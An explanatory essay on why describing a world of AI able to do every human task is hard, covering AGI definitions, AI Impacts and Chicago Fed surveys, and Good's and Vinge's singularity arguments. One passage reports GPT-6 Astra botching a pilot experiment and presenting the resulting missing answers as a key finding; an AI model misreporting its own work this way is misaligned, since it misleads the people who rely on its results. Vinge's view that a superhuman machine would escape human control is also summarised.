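# Describing a World in Which AI Can Do Every Human Task: Why It Is Hard and What Has Been Tried

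## What it means for AI to do every human task

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do. Several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, have said they intend to build it. Economists, computer scientists, philosophers and government planners have tried to work out what people would then live on, how fast science would move, and who would hold power. Much of this work concerns the transition, which includes both the period in which AI goes from doing some human tasks to being able to do all of them and the social change that follows. Their conclusions differ widely, partly because they disagree about the world and partly because they mean different things by "every human task".

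### Definitions of AGI

In a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, Mark Gubrud gave an early definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *AGI*, a briefing from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, cites both definitions but uses the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months.

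These definitions cover different machines. A system that could design bridges, argue appeals and plan drug trials as well as any specialist, but could not carry a tray, would be AGI under METR's wording. Under OpenAI's, the answer depends on how much valuable work is physical and how much counts as "most". OpenAI's charter doesn't define "most" or specify which tasks count, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the American research organisation RAND. Looking after one's own parents, for example, may not count because it is unpaid.

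Doing most human tasks is different enough from doing all of them that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) gives them separate levels on a five-level scale of generality. Level 4 covers the majority of human cognitive domains and level 5 covers all of them. Neither level requires a body. The meaning of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) has also changed from most to all. In a survey published in 2016, it meant a machine that could carry out most professions as well as a typical person. In later surveys, it means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

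Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), define AGI by cognitive ability rather than by jobs, as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory, from the leading psychological theory of human intelligence, and measure them by adapting the tests psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general, so matching it cannot be what "general" means. It also criticizes a definition by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for covering only cognitive tasks and not physical ones like locomotion.

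Most of these definitions don't mention cost, although a machine that costs ten times a worker's wage to do the same job won't replace the worker. Others define AGI by its effects instead of its abilities. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has proposed economic growth of 10 percent a year as the test, and a 2023 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly set the mark at about $100 billion in profits. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects to the profit test because economic value can change with demand even when the machine does not. Under that test, a recession could delay AGI.

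This vagueness affects claims that AGI has arrived. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, did name a test when he reviewed a later rival model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He asked whether the model was as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer, and answered "almost". He noted that this test leaves out most actual jobs.

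### Why "human-level" names no single moment

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point. People differ in schooling, culture and available tools. Nobody has agreed on a list of tasks, on how to combine abilities into one measure, or on how much time and money the AI and the people it is compared with may each spend. Researchers can stipulate all of these. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes scoring AI systems on ten cognitive faculties against a sample of people. It describes one profile above the human median on all ten and another at the 99th percentile on all ten, which hardly anyone alive would fit.

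Stipulation does not remove the deeper trouble, which is that capability is uneven, or "jagged" in the usual word. A system can be superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy. Write $T_i$ for the date on which AI first matches people at task $i$. The date on which it matches them at every task is then the latest of these:

$$T = \max_i T_i$$

By that date, AI has already been at or above human level at task $i$ for a period of $T - T_i$. For arithmetic, this period is already many decades long. The first machine that can do everything a person can do will therefore be far better than people at many tasks, unless AI reaches human level at all tasks around the same time or stops improving at each task once it gets there. Performance on some tasks, such as tying a shoelace, does have a ceiling. But an AGI that resembles a diligent colleague of roughly human ability will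 probably never exist.

An average score can hide a missing ability. A system with full marks on nine faculties and zero on memory averages 90 percent, even though it cannot remember the next day what it learned. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging for this reason and requires high competence in every essential domain.

Results from the second half of 2026 show how wide the gaps are. OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems, in 88 hours. They solved several hundred more open problems within weeks, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. These are the company's own claims, but they concern problems that no person had solved. In October, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, published a test of whether models could do its staff's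 work. Six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. The top two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count that as failure because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece.

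In one failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. A competent research assistant would probably have caught the mistake. The sample is small and comes from one employer, but newer models have not changed the verdict. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others, and none met the employee standard.

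Computer security and freelance work show a similar contrast. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox during testing, according to PYMNTS' *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built from 240 real freelance projects, measures how often an AI's finished work would satisfy a paying client. The best score in July 2026 was 16.1 percent, for Claude Fable 5, as the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026). *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, says the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. That is one reviewer's judgement, although he says most of the feedback he saw was also negative.

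Part of the explanation is how AI learns. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), an opinion piece, observes that AI has done best where data are plentiful, feedback is quick and answers are clearly right or wrong, as in coding, mathematics and weather forecasting. It does worse where results are slow or messy.

AI's current weak spots may not be permanent, so nobody can tell from them which human task it will learn to do last. The best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5 percent in October 2025 and about six times that by July 2026. Leading models could not reliably read an analogue clock "until recently", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding*. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right in one try. AI is improving at physical work too. Stanford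 HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put the success rate of robots at household tasks at only 12 percent, but Anthropic has since claimed, in statements quoted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, that Fable 5.2 can control robots on tasks it never trained for.

### The list of tasks

The argument about $T$ assumed a list of tasks to run through, and no such list exists. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, from Am I Stronger Yet?, complains that people forecast machines able to do everything humans do without anyone having described what humans do. Benchmarks cover what is easy to measure, while the essay's examples include planning a child's summer around camps and the schedules of friends and relatives, and knowing when to stop trying and ask a colleague for help. Its guesses about what AI would find hard, made around early 2025, have held up much less well than its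 complaint about the missing list. One guess was building a business, and Mollick has since had Fable 5.2 write a business plan that would have impressed him from a team of his MBA students, though he stopped before finding out whether it could run the business.

Test designers still have to choose a list. Some sample occupations by their share of the economy or from O*NET, the American government's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call this a mistake, because AI's effects are so uneven and because many tasks already aren't valuable enough to justify the price of the best models. Their benchmark covers eleven fields, including chip design and law, and they deliberately left out government and real estate. That may be sensible for tracking the most valuable uses of AI, but a perfect score would not show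 whether AI can do everything people do.

The list of human tasks also changes as AI takes them on. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study of freelance work conducted with the marketplace Upwork, found clients combining tasks in new ways and a broader mix of work in AI-related postings. Checking AI output is also a growing human task. Mollick spent less than an hour getting a 182-page research paper from Fable 5.2, and no person has fully verified it. AI could therefore master every task on a list from 2026 and still have newer human tasks left to master. For some tasks, customers also want a person to do the work. A patient may prefer a human therapist however good the alternative, so whether AI can "do" that task depends partly on the patient.

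### Capability, deployment and transformation

Even people who agreed on a definition and a list could mean different things by AGI "happening". Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. Capability exists once a system has the ability in question, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when widely used products and workflows include it. Transformation begins when AI has a measurable effect, at a significant scale, on productivity, labour markets, national security or the balance between states.

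An engineer and an economist can both expect AGI to exist by 2030 and still disagree by decades about when it will transform the world. The economist points out that American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing. A similar lag would put the transformation between 2050 and 2070. The engineer replies that software does not need new factory buildings, that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and that a sufficiently capable system might help with its own introduction. Their dispute is about regulation, price, habit and how long firms take to reorganise, so no benchmark result will settle it. A company may also restrict access to a system, as OpenAI did when it limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers.

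Sarma and colleagues write that if one person predicts AGI by 2030 and another predicts no major effect on labour until 2045, both may be right. They also caution that past gaps between the stages may not hold for AI, and that clarifying definitions does not end the argument, because people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

### Forecasts, models and scenarios

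A forecast gives a date or a probability for some event. In 2020, users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected AGI around 2070. By early 2026, they expected it around 2033, using criteria that are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI. Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens, but nobody yet has a track record of forecasting AGI.

A model derives conclusions from stated assumptions. Tom Davidson's 2023 model takes as inputs how readily AI can replace human researchers, how fast hardware gets cheaper and how quickly training becomes more efficient. It outputs a range of speeds at which AI could go from human level to far beyond it. Even a valid derivation can lead to a conclusion that never comes true if the assumptions don't hold in the real world. Sarma and colleagues value Davidson's model because it shows that disagreement over whether change will be gradual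 or sudden comes largely from different expectations about how fast automation will go.

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, and its writer need not think it the most likely one. Defence planners, for example, prepare for attacks they consider improbable. In practice, scenarios, models and forecasts overlap. Readers take a scenario with dates in it for a forecast, and a model becomes a forecast when the modeller enters numbers she believes. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments treat forecasts as a way to structure scenarios.

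People who try to describe a world with such machines face much the same difficulties whichever form they choose. It is unclear exactly what they should be describing. There are few precedents, since farming, factories and electricity changed the work people did without providing a general substitute for human judgement. If the machines are cleverer than the forecaster, she has to predict the actions of machines that can find options she cannot. Concepts such as wages, unemployment and retirement also become less useful, because they were developed for a world in which people work for a living. The outcome also depends heavily on the order of events, such as whether capable robots arrive soon after capable software or long after it, and on what governments, firms and voters do in the meantime, perhaps after reading the forecasts.

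## Two expert surveys on machines that can do every task

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has led four surveys of AI researchers on when machines will be able to do everything people do. In another survey, which ended in February 2026, economists, AI professionals and experienced forecasters estimated how rapid AI progress would affect the American economy. The respondents were well informed, but it is hard to tell how fully they imagined the machines described in the questions.

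### The AI Impacts questions

Grace's team ran its surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published the year before at any of six leading AI venues, and 2,778 people, or 15 percent, replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a journal paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in October 2025, describes two ways the team asked about machines that outdo people at everything. Each version went to a different, randomly chosen group of respondents.

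One version, with 1,714 answers, was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The question counts HLMI as achieved once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore aspects of tasks "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted on a jury, to "Think feasibility, not adoption", and to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

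The other version, which received 774 answers, is about the full automation of labour. It defines an occupation as fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". It includes the same exclusion for juries and the same instruction, "Think feasibility, not adoption." Full automation of labour arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation "machines could be built to carry out the task" better than people and for less money.

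Both questions are therefore about what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them. Some later accounts get this wrong. Sarma and colleagues, in their study for RAND, write that the full-automation estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", which contradicts the instruction. Language models drafted most of that study, and the people who checked it missed the mistake. AI Impacts may have contributed to the confusion, because its web page on the survey, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), gives a shortened definition of full automation that omits the sentence about feasibility.

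### The dates

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve $F_i(t)$ to each person's three points, where $F_i(t)$ is the probability that person $i$ gives to arrival by year $t$. They then averaged the curves of all $n$ respondents:

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

The headline date, often called a median, is the year in which $F(t)$ reaches 50 percent, not the middle respondent's answer.

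| Survey | Respondents | HLMI at 50% | Full automation at 50% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved earlier by 13 years and the full-automation date by 48 years. The latest figures come from a survey that Grace's team published in September 2026 but ran in December 2024, so the answers predate all the AI models of 2025 and 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, reports that the team still could not explain why the two dates are so far apart. It also reports the team's warning that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the team samples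 from.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement. Averaging matters most when respondents are split. Suppose 55 percent of them were certain that full automation would come before 2050 and 45 percent were certain that it would not come before 2200. The averaged curve would cross 50 percent before 2050, but if the percentages were swapped, it would not cross until after 2200. A date as late as 2116 may therefore depend heavily on how many respondents think full automation is very far off.

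### Why the two dates should be close

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, calls the two questions "logically similar". Strictly, full automation of labour should come first if the dates differ at all. Let $T_i$ again be the date on which AI matches people at task $i$, this time on both quality and cost. Let $A$ be the set of all human tasks and $J$ the set of tasks that belong to some occupation. Since $J$ is part of $A$,

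$$\max_{i \in J} T_i \le \max_{i \in A} T_i$$

The left side is the date of full automation and the right side is the date of HLMI. Some tasks, such as bringing up one's own children, belong to $A$ but to no occupation, so machines could in principle take over every job before they could do every task. The respondents put the two dates in the opposite order. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves, but random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups held different views about AI.

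The distinction between tasks and occupations may explain what respondents had in mind, but it doesn't justify a gap of 69 years. HLMI covers every task, including the noticing, deciding and coordinating that an occupation involves. A head nurse, for example, may have to notice that two patients' problems are connected, decide which one can wait and answer for the decision afterwards. If part of the job requires a human being as such, both questions excluded it.

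### Testing the explanations for the gap

Answers to these questions depend on framing. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities and named years, and the other half received fixed years and named probabilities. For HLMI, the first group put a 50 percent chance 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away, twice as far. This difference cannot itself explain the gap between the HLMI and full-automation dates, because both dates combine the two formats. That gap is also larger, since the combined forecasts put HLMI 24 years away and full automation 93, almost four times as far.

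Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue undisturbed, so people who expected a war or a collapse might have given later dates for full automation. Those dates would be much later only if they thought such a disaster was very likely. If respondents gave a 10 percent chance to a disaster that stopped AI for good, the date for full automation would be the year in which the undisturbed forecast reached about 56 percent instead of 50. The HLMI forecast rose from 10 percent in 2027 to 50 percent in 2047, so the extra six points would probably add only a few years.

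The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, and estimated when that would happen. So they had just thought about the hardest occupations to automate, which determine the date of full automation. People who answered the HLMI question had no such prompt and may have imagined a generally clever machine without considering which tasks would be hardest for it.

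In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest two further possibilities that the journal version leaves out, based on tests in which people explained aloud how they understood the questions while taking the survey. Respondents may have counted physical work when thinking about occupations but not tasks, or they may have taken full automation to require adoption, despite being told otherwise.

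The respondents' lists of the occupations they expected to be automated last count somewhat against the explanation about physical work. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and the arts, entertainment and sport with 39. If physical skill had been the main worry, electricians and plumbers would probably have been nearer the top. Healthcare does include a lot of manual work, so the explanation may still hold for some respondents.

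No one has run a comparable test of the adoption reading, but it is plausible. A question about "labour" brings to mind employers, unions, licences and pensions, which all change slowly. The RAND study shows that even people who write about forecasting for a living can overlook the instruction.

Other answers suggest that respondents didn't fully picture the end state in the HLMI question either. In one of the 2023 survey's 39 milestone questions, respondents gave AI a 50 percent chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. That is three years later than their date for machines that beat people at every task, yet a forecast for every task should rarely come before the forecast for one of them. The comparison isn't perfect, since about 250 people answered each milestone question and a machine could outperform mathematicians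 without solving the hardest problems.

The mathematics forecast looks poor for another reason. If OpenAI's claim to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem holds up, AI reached that milestone after about three years. The respondents had expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems. Knowing how AI systems work gave them little sense of which human abilities AI would match first.

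Respondents were similarly cautious about what would follow HLMI. Told to assume that it existed, they gave a median chance of 10 percent that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years, and 60 percent within thirty. "Vastly better" could mean vastly cheaper. Many respondents thought that thirty years might not be enough, even though a machine that already beats people at every task on both quality and cost could presumably be copied and improved.

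None of this establishes which date is closer to the truth. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the way to human-level performance their own fields had come during their careers. Projecting that pace forward gave a median of 19 more years, which is close to the HLMI forecast and far from the full-automation one. But a researcher who extrapolates progress in image recognition isn't considering surgery or management. The gap most likely arose because HLMI respondents did not search for the hardest tasks and some full-automation respondents were thinking about adoption. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, Grace recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates. Quoting only 2047 or only 2116 hides how much the forecast depends on the question's wording.

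### The 2026 survey on the economy

The AI Impacts surveys mostly ask when such machines will exist. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked how AI would affect growth, work and wealth in the United States. They collected answers from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a proven record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The paper usually groups the AI company staff and policy researchers together as AI experts.

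Respondents spent eight hours on the survey on average and received $100 an hour. But only 147 of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted, about 3 percent, finished it. Of the 69 economists, 43 work on growth and technology, 24 work on AI, and two are well-known figures such as Nobel laureates. The economists were younger and more often European than the invited economists as a whole, so the researchers reweighted their answers by experience and region.

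Everyone gave an overall forecast and then further forecasts for three scenarios, each describing what AI can do by the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. It can top up an online grocery order, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
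- In the moderate scenario, AI is an effective collaborator. Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days. Robots wash dishes as fast as people do, and driverless taxis can go anywhere that a human driver can.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Automated researchers compress years of work into months or even days. AI outdoes every freelance software engineer, customer service agent, paralegal and clerical worker, and it can write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and negotiate the contract. Robots can assist in any home or factory in the world.

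A capability counted only if AI could exercise it as cheaply and reliably as people do. According to the instructions, the scenarios describe what AI can do, and regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing organisations could delay its use. The rapid scenario therefore comes close to describing AI that can do every task, but its wording is "most", which leaves some tasks to people.

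On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6 percent, the moderate scenario 47.4 percent and the rapid scenario 14.0 percent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario the lowest probability of any group, 12.6 percent, and the public gave it 18.1 percent.

### Growth, work and wealth

The growth forecasts were modest, as the medians for annual growth in American GDP show:

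| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

An economy that grows by 2.5 percent a year doubles in about 28 years, compared with about 20 years at 3.5 percent and about 13 at 5.3 percent. Even the overall forecasts are a little higher than those of most government agencies and private forecasters, who typically forecast 2.0 percent over the medium run. But a rise from 2.5 to 3.5 percent is a small effect for machines that surpass people at most of what they do, and the American economy grew at a similar rate after the Second World War.

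The medians don't show how uncertain respondents were. Respondents also gave a low figure that they thought growth had a 10 percent chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a 10 percent chance of exceeding. For the late 2040s under rapid progress, the median low and high figures were 1.0 and 7.0 percent among economists, and 2.3 and 9.3 percent among AI experts. Some experts forecast growth well above 10 percent.

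Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was about 62 percent at the time of the survey. The median respondent in each group expected only a small decline overall, of the kind that demographic change would produce anyway. With rapid AI progress, the economists expected participation to fall to 55 percent by 2050. The experts attributed about half of that fall, or around 10 million lost jobs, to AI. The economists also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of wealth by then. Karger and colleagues note that participation was this low before large numbers of women entered paid work, and that wealth was this concentrated before the Second World War.

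### Where the experts disagree

Forecasters could disagree about the economy because they disagree about what machines will be able to do, or because they disagree about how machines with given abilities would affect the economy. Cunningham argued in 2025 that the first kind of disagreement mattered most. Karger and colleagues tested his claim with a variance decomposition, which divides the variation among forecasts by source.

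In simplified form, the reasoning goes like this. Suppose person $i$ gives scenario $s$ the probability $p_{is}$ and expects growth of $y_{is}$ if it happens. Her overall forecast should then be roughly the average of her three scenario forecasts, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is:

$$y_i \approx \sum_s p_{is}\,y_{is}$$

Let $\bar p_s$ and $\bar y_s$ be the group's average probability and growth forecast for scenario $s$, and let $\bar y$ be its average overall forecast. Her distance from the group is then approximately

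$$y_i - \bar y \approx \sum_s (p_{is} - \bar p_s)\,\bar y_s + \sum_s \bar p_s\,(y_{is} - \bar y_s)$$

The first sum is the part that comes from her views on the pace of AI progress, and the second is the part that comes from her views on what AI would do to the economy. (A further term, usually small, appears when she differs from the group on both.) Comparing how widely each part varies from person to person shows which kind of disagreement is larger.

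The published forecasts allow a rough estimate of how much overall growth forecasts change with disagreement about the probability of rapid progress and about growth in each scenario. The middle half of economists gave the rapid scenario a probability between 7 and 20 percent. If two economists at opposite ends of that range agree that growth in the late 2040s would be 3.5 percent after rapid progress and 2.3 percent otherwise, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.16 percentage points. These growth figures roughly reproduce the economists' overall forecast of 2.5 percent. If both economists instead give rapid progress a 14 percent probability, but one expects it to bring growth of 3.5 percent and the other expects 5.3 percent, the median AI expert's figure, their overall forecasts differ by 0.25 points. If they also differ by half a point about growth in the slow and moderate scenarios,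 that adds another 0.43 points, because those scenarios have a combined probability of 86 percent.

This is only an illustration, but it is consistent with the paper's result. For long-run outcomes, Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI and less about how fast it will arrive. They also find more disagreement within each group than between groups. Two economists could therefore agree that AI will advance quickly and still disagree about growth.

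The result needs careful interpretation because the scenarios stop in 2030 and the long-run forecasts are for 2050. Two people can accept the same rapid scenario and still imagine very different machines twenty years later. Their forecasts then differ partly because they disagree about later AI progress, but the decomposition counts this as disagreement about economic effects. It also does not separate respondents who think carefully about how slowly firms adopt new machines from those who never really imagined the machines, since both would give low growth forecasts for the rapid scenario.

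### Two readings of the modest forecasts

On a favourable reading, the economists know how slowly technology spreads. They explained their near-trend overall forecasts by adoption lags, demographic pressures, policy responses, possible shortages of infrastructure and the record of earlier general-purpose technologies. The instructions included an invitation to consider such delays. This reading is clearly right for the near-term forecasts, because the growth figure covers 2025 to 2029 and the scenario describes what AI can do by the end of 2030. Someone could accept the whole scenario and still expect ordinary growth in most of those years.

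The figures for the late 2040s are harder to judge. By then, the machines would have existed for about fifteen years or more. If they spread as slowly as electricity did in American factories, the large gains would come just after the forecasts end. Sceptics who regard AI as a normal technology expect a similar delay. An economist who shares that view could forecast 3.5 percent for 2050 and still expect a transformed economy later.

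But some of the usual reasons for delay do not apply in the survey's rapid scenario. New machines often spread slowly because they are expensive or unreliable at first, and in this scenario AI is already as cheap and reliable as the people who do the work. Regulation, habit and reorganisation could still slow adoption, but it is less clear why they would hold back most firms in most industries for fifteen years when any competitor could use the same machines. Economic models in which machines can do all work produce growth rates far above what the median economist expected.

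The width of the forecasts suggests that respondents took the scenario at least partly seriously. Someone who ignored it would be unlikely to give a one-in-ten chance that growth would exceed 7 percent. The AI experts' median of 5.3 percent fits either reading, since they may have taken the description of the machines more literally or may know less about how firms adopt technology.

The AI Impacts surveys give some reason to suspect that respondents did not fully absorb the premise. Researchers gave much later dates when the question mentioned labour, although they were told to ignore adoption. Economists may likewise have started from the labour market they know and adjusted it a little. They would have had more reason to do so, since they were told to consider delays.

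To separate the two readings, a survey could also ask economists what growth would be if firms were already using these machines wherever they are cheaper than people. If economists gave much higher figures, slow adoption would explain most of their caution. If they stayed near 3.5 percent, they would need another argument, perhaps that the few tasks still left to people would limit growth in the rest of the economy.

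## The claim that nothing can be predicted beyond human-level intelligence

Karger and colleagues asked economists to give numerical estimates for an economy in which machines surpass people at most of what people do. According to an older argument, nobody can do that with any confidence. It includes two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that machines able to design machines would set off runaway growth in intelligence, and the second is that people cannot foresee what would follow.

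### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good made the case for runaway growth in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). His argument has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can, by definition, far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
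4. Those machines could design better ones still, so there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people ever need to make.

Step 3 follows from the first two. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, a better designer could presumably have designed a better one, so the machine should be able to improve on itself. This is less clear if nobody designed the machine in Good's sense. He thought its builders would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought, but today's developers train large networks on huge amounts of data and only partly understand the results. A machine could be a better engineer than anyone alive and still be unable to produce a better model without a training run ten times as large.

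Step 4 needs more than Good gave it. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 percent more capable, which designs one that is 5 percent more capable again, and that each further gain is half the one before. Improvement never stops, but total capability never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting point:

$$\prod_{k=0}^{\infty}\left(1+\frac{0.1}{2^k}\right)\approx 1.21$$

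An intelligence explosion requires gains that don't shrink this quickly. How quickly they would shrink depends on how hard research becomes, which doesn't follow from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

### Vinge's further claim

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence "the Singularity", a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought that science-fiction writers had noticed the problem first, because they try to write specific stories about what technology may do, and that more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future".

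Vinge quotes Good's conclusion together with its condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He rejects the condition, writing that such a machine would not be humanity's tool any more than people are the tools of rabbits. Good thought the machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century, while Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

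Vinge relies mostly on analogies to support the claim that nothing can be predicted beyond human-level intelligence. Animals adapt only about as fast as natural selection works, but people can test ideas in their heads and so adapt thousands of times faster. He argues that machines that run such tests faster still would differ from people as much as people differ from other animals. Vinge also distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running at high speed, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different kind. He suggests that a dog's mind would not reach any human insight even if it ran very fast for a thousand years.

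A weakly superhuman machine would be partly predictable, because it would resemble a large research institute with a great deal of time, and people know something about what such institutes produce. The opaque wall therefore depends on strong superhumanity, which Vinge found hard to describe. A single strongly superhuman machine would be just as hard to foresee if it never improved, so the wall does not require Good's intelligence explosion.

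### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used chess to show what someone can and cannot predict about a cleverer agent. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines Garry Kasparov playing "Mr. G", a mere grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell the two apart by their moves. Whichever of them is about to move, he can only guess the move that looks best to him, so his guess is the same for both. He nevertheless expects Kasparov to win. If $m$ is the next move in some position, his beliefs look like this:

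$$P(m \mid \text{Kasparov}) = P(m \mid \text{Mr. G})$$

$$P(\text{win} \mid \text{Kasparov}) > P(\text{win} \mid \text{Mr. G})$$

Vinge is right about the moves, almost by definition. A novice who could predict every one of Kasparov's moves could play them himself and would be as strong as Kasparov. But a novice who can't predict the moves may still know something about the result.

A commenter in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, objected that coins behave the same way. Nobody can predict a single toss, but a thousand tosses will almost certainly give between 45 and 55 percent heads, and a coin isn't intelligent. The objection shows that unpredictable steps with a predictable result are not a sign of intelligence. But the forecast about the coin comes from the odds on each toss, while the forecast about Kasparov comes from knowing what he is trying to do.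 A novice who thought Kasparov might be losing on purpose to encourage a child could not predict that he would win.

The chess prediction therefore requires a known goal and known rules, which define winning and limit the moves Kasparov can make. It also requires a gap in skill, since the novice has no idea who will win between two players of Kasparov's strength.

Only some parts of a society meet these conditions. A firm that tells its AI to raise profits gives it a fairly clear goal, and company law changes slowly. An outsider can reasonably expect that firm to beat its competitors if it alone has the AI, but not if they all have equally good systems. Over longer periods, the players can also change the rules by lobbying for new laws or finding gaps in old ones, and a cleverer player would presumably be better at both. Voters, parents and churches want different things and have no agreed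 measure of success.

A correct prediction of who wins may still leave out what people most want to know. The novice knows that Kasparov will checkmate Mr. G, but not which of Kasparov's pawns will still be on the board. Similarly, someone could correctly predict that AI companies will prosper without saying what will happen to nurses.

### What critics think can still be foreseen

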